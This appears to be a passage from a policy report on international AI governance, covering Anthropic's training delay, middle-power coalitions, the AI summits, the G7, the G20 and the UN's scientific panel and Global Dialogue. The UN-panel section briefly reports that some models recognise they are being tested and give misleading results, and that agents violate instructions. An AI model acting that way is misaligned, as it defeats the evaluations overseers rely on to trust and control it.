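Anthropic gave a small example of unilateral restraint in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

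Anthropic stopped one stage of training for six weeks while the rest of its research and development continued. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, the pause postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the length of the pause.

A short pause in pretraining would probably achieve little even if every company joined, so acting alone explains only part of the result. The same group found larger effects from a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimated that if it lasted throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Amodei's proposed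 legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and gets 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 for the 60-day one. During the wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

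These numbers are rough. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. The estimates also depend on when AI will automate its own development, which nobody knows. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted "huge weaknesses" in the model's original method, which extrapolated from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. They preferred a new method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they and their colleagues had moved their forecasts much earlier and warned that their hurried modelling might contain errors.

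A pause can also have effects that a count of days doesn't measure. Anthropic may end up with better-protected weights, and a rival may feel pressure to follow. But outsiders cannot easily tell what the company gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and was due for a gap anyway. A government that announced a pause on its own would face the same suspicion from Beijing or Washington.

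### Middle powers acting first

Countries such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom are unlikely to win a race to superintelligence, but they would suffer from a catastrophe that someone else caused. Some researchers therefore want them to act without waiting for the superpowers. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (including Andrea Miotti, who also proposed MAGIC) suggested that a group of these countries renounce superintelligence and restrict trade in AI technology with countries that do not. The group would increase the pressure on those outside as more states joined, and eventually even a superpower might find it better to join.

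The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have leverage through the supply chain and their markets. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply many of the specialised materials. Together these countries also buy a large share of the AI services American companies sell.

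In the first version of the worked game, racing alone is worth 3.5 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Suppose the middle powers credibly threatened to shut out any country that broke away, and that this cut the basic reward for racing alone, before counting the risk of catastrophe, from 4 to 3.4. Racing alone would then be worth 2.9 with that risk included, and mutual restraint would become stable. The middle powers could therefore make restraint stable by slightly reducing the reward for racing alone. Mutual racing would be stable too, so the superpowers would still have to trust each other.

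The objections are serious, though:

- The superpowers can retaliate. ASML's machines contain American parts, and several of these countries depend on the United States for their defence. When the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, they did so under American pressure and against China. Neither has yet used this power against Washington.
- Export limits act slowly. They reduce the supply of future chips but leave the existing stock in place, and they give China another reason to build its own machines.
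- The coalition would need a common rule, and middle powers' laws do not yet agree even on which models they cover.
- Some members want a frontier industry of their own, and would be renouncing something they still hope to have.

A coalition that covered only the chip supply chain could be small, which would help, but it could fail if one supplier country began to license sales that the others had refused. Middle powers can also act as conveners, as Britain hopes to do with its proposed Manchester Compact, but that requires much less of them than refusing to sell to a customer.

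### Opening membership to everyone

Universal membership has the strongest claim to legitimacy, because a failure of frontier AI could harm people in countries that had no say in building it. It also removes the havens that a smaller deal leaves, where developers could operate outside the rules. It is usually the right choice for technical standards and capacity building, since each new member adds a market for the standards or a recipient of the support, and few countries can do much damage by staying out.

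A limit on frontier AI that needs every country's agreement usually ends up weak, because negotiators tend to remove whatever the most reluctant government dislikes or leave it for each state to decide. Even the Council of Europe's convention, which is not a universal treaty, left the treatment of private companies to each state. One sign of a diluted text is that governments sign quickly and none of them has to change a law, a budget or a company's plans.

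A drafter can avoid some of this by giving members different duties. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has one set of obligations for the five recognised nuclear powers and another for everyone else. An AI treaty could ask most states only to report large data centres and refuse to host prohibited training runs, while the few that can build frontier systems accept limits and inspection. Many non-nuclear states came to resent the NPT's two classes, so states that can't build frontier systems would probably want something in return, such as access to the technology.

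The treaty must also specify which ratifications bring it into force. If any twenty countries are enough, the treaty may bind its members while leaving China or the United States free of its limits. Requiring certain countries to ratify prevents this, but gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it and has still not entered into force. An AI treaty could name only the two or three countries whose absence would make its limits pointless, and let everyone else join when they are ready.

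## Using summits, the G7 and the G20

A government that cannot wait years for a treaty will usually take its proposal to a summit. The AI summits, the G7 and the G20 have all dealt with AI since 2023. The host of each AI summit decides whom to invite. The G7 has seven rich democracies and the EU as members. The G20 has 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, so it includes both the United States and China. None of the three can make law, and none has a permanent secretariat. The host sets the agenda and writes the first draft, then hands over to another government.

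### The AI summits

Britain called the Bletchley summit of November 2023 to discuss a single subject, promising in a government paper beforehand "a focused and deep discussion on AI safety at the frontier". In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and left each country to choose its own policies. On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed with several leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and the summit commissioned a scientific report on AI risks.

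The Seoul summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain in May 2024, aimed to turn those intentions into practice. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Companies have kept these promises unevenly. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

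France and India chaired the Paris summit in February 2025 and widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use, market concentration and access for poorer countries. About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against stifling AI with regulation, and his colleague Michael Kratsios later described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with initial pledges of about $400 million.

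Development had become the main theme by the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said on the Friday that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The next day, the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, along with China and every other member of the G7.

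The text explains how it could do both. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, countries agree to foster a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty", and only "take note" of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. The summit also produced the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, which Millennium Post's *AI for All* lists among the main outcomes. Fortune (2026) reported that leading AI companies voluntarily promised to share aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in more languages. Neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities, which were the main subject of the Seoul commitments.

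| Summit text | Signed by | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones that both the United States and China have signed, and neither required them to change anything. The ministers in Seoul asked for somewhat more, and China did not sign. Four summits are too few to establish a pattern, and China may have objected to the forum rather than the content. But a host who wants both countries to sign will be under pressure to remove anything that would require either to change what it does.

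Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Britain will chair the G20 that year, and the UN will hold its own AI dialogue in New York in May. Officials will therefore negotiate at least three texts on AI within months of one another, and a government that dislikes one draft can say it prefers to discuss the matter elsewhere.

### The safety report and the testing network

The most durable results of the early summits are a scientific report and a group of government laboratories.

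The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN contributed to the interim version of May 2024, according to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which provided the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Between these two editions, Bengio's team began to publish shorter updates because annual reports had become too infrequent.

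The report sets out where scientists disagree and doesn't recommend policies. This makes it easier for governments with different policies to support, though Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the second edition. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the report in a 2025 letter to Parliament on the risk that AI models themselves, as well as people who misuse them, might cause harm (Kyle). This is modest evidence of influence, since Kyle's own department ran the report's secretariat. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, now competes with the report and covers much of the same ground.

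At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed that their AI safety institutes should cooperate. A network of these institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

In the network's first joint exercises, several institutes ran the same tests on the same model, partly to see whether they would get the same results. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later rounds covered models working in several languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Consistent results matter because a treaty cannot use a test score as a limit if laboratories in Tokyo and London get different scores for the same model.

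The British and American institutes and their international network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a few months later the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name suits a group whose American member works for a government that dislikes talk of AI safety. It describes the joint tests accurately but leaves out their purpose.

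Individual institutes remain active. Britain's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But a month later, President Trump put other agencies in charge of a new voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether CAISI's testing would be connected to the scheme.

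The network's main weakness is that membership gives an institute no right to test more than developers agree to show it. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, which coordinates the network, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Developers can also refuse other members, such as Kenya.

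Both products also depend heavily on the British government, which has supplied the report's secretariat and coordinates the network. A future British government that lost interest could damage both. A drafter who wants a summit product to last should spread its funding across several countries from the start.

### The G7's Hiroshima Process

The G7 addressed companies directly. Its leaders began the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023, and on 30 October, two days before Bletchley, they agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. The code asks developers to:

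- test for risks before and after release;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do;
- share information about incidents;
- protect model weights against theft;
- help people to recognise AI-generated content.

At first nobody outside a company could tell whether it followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD, which works closely with the G7, partly addressed this by launching a reporting scheme. Companies answer a standard set of questions about how they identify risks, test and secure their models, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations filed reports in the first round. The common format helps outsiders compare companies, and a false answer could embarrass the company that gave it. But reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not inspect companies to verify their answers.

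The process has continued through three changes of host, although its political backing looks weaker. G7 countries updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, Tanner and colleagues note, but the leaders did not mention the process in any of their texts at the Évian summit in June. The ministers' priorities have also changed. Their declaration under Canada in December 2025 covered "AI for growth" (G7, 2025), but under France less than six months later, AI safety was first on the list (G7, 2026).

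At Évian, leaders from several AI companies had lunch with heads of government and offered to help develop common standards. Writing for Brookings, Tom Wheeler urged the G7 to accept, as long as the standards were enforceable and the process served more than corporate interests. The second condition matters because companies can usually send more engineers to a standards committee than a ministry or a charity can. A G7 standard would apply to Chinese developers only when they wanted to sell in G7 markets.

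### The G20 statement of September 2026

The G20 adopted non-binding AI principles, drawn from the OECD's, under Japan's presidency in 2019. Later hosts have added their own concerns. Italy emphasised labour rights, privacy and accountability in 2021, according to Cambridge's Bennett School (2025). Brazil's ministers discussed AI for "inequalities reduction" (G20, 2024), and South Africa's 2025 meeting called for global AI governance in which developing countries could participate meaningfully (G20 Research Group).

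The United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* that American leadership in technology would be brittle if other countries wrote the rules. Less than a year later, the United States chaired the G20 and supervised the drafting.

Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official announced that the US would ask them not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to trust and safety. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but that governments cite its wording when they act at home.

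The ministers adopted their statement by consensus on 2 September, and the British government published it on GOV.UK two days later (G20, 2026). Its six parts cover innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards, and supply chains. Its most important sentence for a drafter calls on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over how they govern emerging technologies, while leaving them free to join international discussions (G20). The statement contains nothing on frontier AI, loss of control or incident reporting. The ministers affirmed that consumers would choose between models through free competition.

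G20 ministers also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which advise governments to rely on existing laws where possible, limit new rules to gaps, and consider what is lost by delaying a technology. Jiji Press reported the outcome under the headline *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*. The headline describes roughly what Washington wanted, but the principles are worded more softly. Governments "aim to" follow them, often only "where appropriate", and may apply them flexibly.

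Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that all 20 members agreed (IANS, 2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) noted that they included China and Russia. The sovereignty sentence helps explain why they agreed, because it protects the EU's AI Act and China's controls on content as well as America's preference for few rules. Washington did not get a promise that no new bodies would be created. The words about "international discussions" leave room for a later host to propose one, though any member that dislikes the proposal can now quote the first half of the sentence against it.

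### The Manchester Compact

Britain, the next G20 host, is already seeking a global AI deal. Before the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Andy Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker" with good relations in Washington, Beijing and Brussels (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). The offer became more urgent on 29 November, when the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

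The directors warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) carried these passages. The directors did not predict a catastrophe, but a government can act on the lack of evidence without first settling how likely one is.

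Burnham announced the compact the next day. The Prime Minister's Office lists four principles, each of which leaves a good deal for negotiators to decide:

| Principle | What negotiators still have to settle |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Which systems it covers, and what test shows that someone can really stop one |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | What counts as an incident, who receives the report, and how many hours "quick" means |
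| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | Who chooses the experts, what they may see, and what happens if a developer refuses |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and kept from bad actors | Whether this is a duty at all, and if so, whose |

The principle about incidents is probably the easiest to make precise. A British cybersecurity bill before Parliament would require firms in essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, so Britain could propose a similar deadline for AI. The principle about public confidence is the weakest, because no one could show that a government had broken it.

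The compact could fail for several reasons, and American opposition is the most serious. Trump has called warnings of an existential threat from AI a hoax, and in early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He favoured a voluntary accord with six American technology companies. His position may be less fixed than it sounds, since he discussed human control of AI with Xi seven weeks later. Even so, the compact's call for independent checks goes well beyond anything in the Chapel Hill statement.

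Britain also has little to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that a few American and Chinese companies dominate advanced AI, and that Britain cannot be sure on what terms it will get access to their systems. Britain's strongest asset is the AI Security Institute's expertise, which Burnham has offered to other countries. There are difficulties at home too. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes disagreements inside the British government, and Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) warns that the prime minister's timetable could shift.

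The leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and Burnham has admitted that the world cannot wait that long. The UN's scientific panel found that AI agents' capacity to handle software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold in the twelve months between the announcement and the summit, and an agreement based on 2026 systems could be out of date before anyone endorsed it.

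The G20's response to the financial crisis is a hopeful precedent for AI because it produced a lasting institution without a treaty. At the 2009 London summit, chaired by Gordon Brown, leaders created the Financial Stability Board, a body without treaty powers whose members agree to let one another review how they apply financial standards. The board still exists, and in 2026 its chair warned G20 finance ministers about cyberattacks that use AI. But the crisis had already cost every G20 member a great deal of money by the time the leaders met, and each member had a financial regulator ready to carry out what they agreed. Most of the damage from AI is still only predicted, many countries have no equivalent regulator, and the United States has asked the G20 not to build anything.

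The G20's membership is still a strong reason to try. It includes the two leading AI powers, as well as Japan, South Korea and the EU, which hold important parts of the chip supply chain, but not Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Burnham might also do better to seek a modest deal on incident reports from all members and a stronger one on testing from those willing, much as Britain did on the second day at Bletchley.

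### When a summit is worth using, and how to spot an empty one

The best argument for using these meetings is speed. The testing network met six months after leaders endorsed the idea in Seoul, while the Council of Europe's convention had only one ratification more than two years after its adoption. Hosts can also invite companies, which hold most of the knowledge about frontier systems, and can drop an approach that isn't working.

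The same freedom lets the next host drop an approach that is working. Paris did not have to continue Seoul's work on risk thresholds, or New Delhi to check what had become of it. None of the four summit texts obliges governments to report on their follow-up. The Hiroshima scheme comes closest, but its reports come from companies and are voluntary. Summits therefore suit jobs that a few willing governments can start at once, such as a scientific report, joint tests or a list of emergency contacts. They are poorly suited to limiting frontier AI, because a limit has to hold for years and under several hosts.

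Drafters can make governments more likely to carry out a summit commitment by naming an office to do the work, funding it for at least three years, and setting a date on which each government must publish its progress. The text can also commit the next host to putting that progress on its agenda, although nobody can force the host to comply.

Some signs that a summit has produced only words are visible on the day, and others take a few months:

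- Most of the verbs are "recognise", "aim to" and "take note", and no sentence combines a named actor, a task and a deadline.
- Governments with opposing policies sign at once and none announces a change. New Delhi's count rose from 86 countries on the day of the declaration to 89 within a week (Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026), which suggests that signing cost very little.
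- The host announces a new platform or charter without a budget, staff or a person in charge.
- Six months later, officials cannot point to a law, a test or a spending decision that they would not have made anyway.
- The next host's text leaves out the earlier promises, and no government complains.

Britain's compact will face an early version of this test within days. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit in mid-December. If they define an incident and set a deadline for reporting one, other governments will have a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

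## Using the United Nations General Assembly

All 193 UN members, including the many that summit hosts rarely invite, have an equal vote in the General Assembly. Since 2024 they have used it to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Members made the early decisions without a vote but disagreed on the two most recent.

| Date | Decision | How members took it |
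|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, led by the US | Without a vote |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity building, led by China | Without a vote |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, which promises a panel and a dialogue | Without a vote |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, which sets the rules for both | Without a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
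| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance, in committee | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions |

### From an advisory report to resolution 79/325

In October 2023 Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which delivered its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The body found that 118 UN members, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, as Mills (2026) recalls in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. Its proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund for poorer countries. It also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but didn't recommend one yet.

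By then the Assembly had already passed two resolutions. The United States led the first under President Biden, and it calls on governments to avoid AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. China led the second, on helping countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, and the United States supported it. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said his country had acted because the gap between developed and developing countries was widening, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. Each country put its preferred subject on the record, and could easily support the other's text because neither resolution obliges governments to do anything.

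The Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology, took up the proposals for an AI panel and dialogue. Governments needed another eleven months to agree on the details, in talks led by Spain and Costa Rica. The United States did not demand a vote on the AI resolution, 79/325, though it demanded one the same morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

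### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets the rules for choosing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general publishes criteria, invites applications, considers governments' nominations and recommends 40 people. The Assembly then appoints the members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

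The first 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The United States, China and Germany have two members each. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

The Panel summarises existing research in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can also publish shorter briefs. It cannot cover military AI. The resolution gives it no power to demand data from companies or test unreleased models.

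In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Its complaint suggests a weakness in the rules, which require members to disclose their interests but leave governments to judge whether someone with official ties can act independently.

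The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. Several findings bear directly on what a drafter can write:

- Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.
- Some models can recognise that they are being tested and give misleading results, which weakens any limit based on a test score.
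- Nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and evidence of violations is accumulating.
- Human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement. Putting a person at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to company codes, but they rarely include a measure of whether they work.

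The Panel's finding on oversight matters most for the current talks about human control. It suggested that people handle tasks that involve high uncertainty or ethical judgement, and those that machines cannot yet verify. A treaty could build on this division of tasks more easily than on the phrase "human control" alone.

The Panel also listed questions it could not settle. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the risk of a deliberate pandemic remains poorly understood. It called the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

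Much of this was already in the International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites for the evidence dilemma. So far the Panel has added a broader membership more than new science. Its members affirmed only "broad" agreement, and none had to endorse every point. They also came close to a recommendation when they called a UN-based platform for talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". The first full report is due in 2027.

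### Why the Dialogue produces only a summary

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Ministers speak, the Panel presents its report, and governments discuss set themes with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They pick the main topics and write a summary, which no government has to approve.

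This arrangement is practical because 193 governments could hardly negotiate a useful text in two days. Co-chairs can record a disagreement or an idea from a charity without asking permission. But a government that never agreed to a summary can ignore it. Organisers described the meeting as a "dialogue of dialogues" that would complement existing efforts without centralising them, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

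### What happened in Geneva

The first session took place on 6–7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the UN's telecommunications agency. More than 3,000 people came, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

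1. AI can do a great deal for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it, as well as getting access.
2. Gaps in computing power, connectivity, data and skills still determine who benefits, so poorer countries need sustained investment.
3. Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
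4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

Very few governments would object to any of these. None of them mentions loss of control or limits on frontier AI, although the Panel presented its warnings on the opening day. This partly reflects what most governments wanted from the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that, in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

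Military AI was outside the mandate. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab add that domestic surveillance was largely missing and that speakers seldom identified which companies or governments were responsible for the harms they described. The United States sent no minister, but it did send a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta nevertheless list the country's absence among the limitations.

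In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the meeting as a start and praised the co-chairs, but said that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoria on specific uses, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The four areas of convergence include no such bans or moratoria.

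According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the sessions on safety and on human rights ran at the same time, so a country that had sent only one expert had to miss one of them.

Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines, and to give regulators practical tools such as procurement standards. Procurement is probably the easiest place to begin. A ministry that buys AI systems can demand information from the seller without waiting for a treaty, and sellers would find it harder to refuse if several countries asked the same questions.

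### The next session and the 2027 review

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Like their predecessors, they must write a summary, but they must also consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This is the first time the process is meant to produce something that states have agreed on.

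Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Member states can decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The current Panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. If the understandings only repeat the four areas from Geneva, the extra step will have achieved little.

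Funding is another early test, because a universal forum loses much of its point if the countries it was meant to include can't afford to attend. The resolution tells the secretary-general to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, including from companies. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* warned early on that neither body would be credible without secure funding. In November 2026 Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to take part properly in the New York session.

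### The American objections and the replies

The Trump administration opposes the UN's role on principle. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at a UN debate in September 2025 (Axios, 2025) and again in New Delhi months later. When members voted on the Panel in February 2026, the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

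The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the replies. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and said these countries must have a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain's delegate argued that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. Britain supported the Panel but told its members to publish their working methods, including how they would handle disagreements.

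The American objection is weak as a description of the two bodies, because the Panel may not recommend policies and the Dialogue cannot adopt rules. It makes more sense as a worry about what might come next. Guterres opened the Geneva session by calling for a global governance system, and a majority of members could later try to give the UN a stronger role. The Russian draft, which affirms the UN's part in convening discussion of civilian AI for development, will have reinforced that worry in Washington.

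The United States was far from alone in opposing the draft. The EU complained that it was an attempt to influence the 2027 review before talks had properly begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia replied that it was not duplicating existing bodies. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates they had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Many governments that want the UN involved in AI are evidently unwilling to let one country change the terms of that involvement.

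### Whether a universal forum can matter

The first argument for using the Assembly is that it includes the 118 countries that the advisory body found outside the main initiatives. Rules made without these countries will look as if they were aimed against them. Their governments also have information that developers need. Safeguards often work less well in languages with little training data, and a scam in East Africa may use mobile payment systems that a test designed in California would miss.

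However, the Assembly has almost no power over the countries that build frontier AI. Members have equal votes, but by the Panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for the other 191 members. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion doubted the Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific issues. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra.

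That seems about right for limits on frontier AI. But the Assembly is a better venue than any summit for shared evidence, capacity building and common definitions, because none of these depends on forcing anyone to comply.

### What the Assembly could do next

The easiest step would be to give the Panel a precise question. Its members say they are ready to take on tasks from governments, and a brief on what counts as a serious AI incident, or on how to measure human oversight, would help every other negotiation. Member states could also renew the Dialogue for several years and put the common understandings into a resolution that asks each government to report on them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a step-by-step plan for acting on the Dialogue's priorities.

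To open treaty negotiations, a group of states would have to draft a resolution creating a negotiating committee, with a mandate, a timetable and a budget. The Assembly can normally pass such a resolution by a simple majority of those voting yes or no, but questions that it treats as important need two-thirds. The Russian draft would have won a simple majority with 79 votes to 57, but it would have needed 91 of those 136 votes to reach two-thirds.

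The UN tax convention is a recent precedent. In November 2023 developing countries, led by the African Group, won a committee vote to start work on it by 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions (VATupdate's *UN Second Committee Approves Draft Resolutions on International Tax Cooperation* (2023)). Formal talks began in 2025, and the United States walked out at the start. The other countries carried on, and a text is due in 2027. A majority can therefore open negotiations over the objections of rich countries, but it can't make those countries take part.

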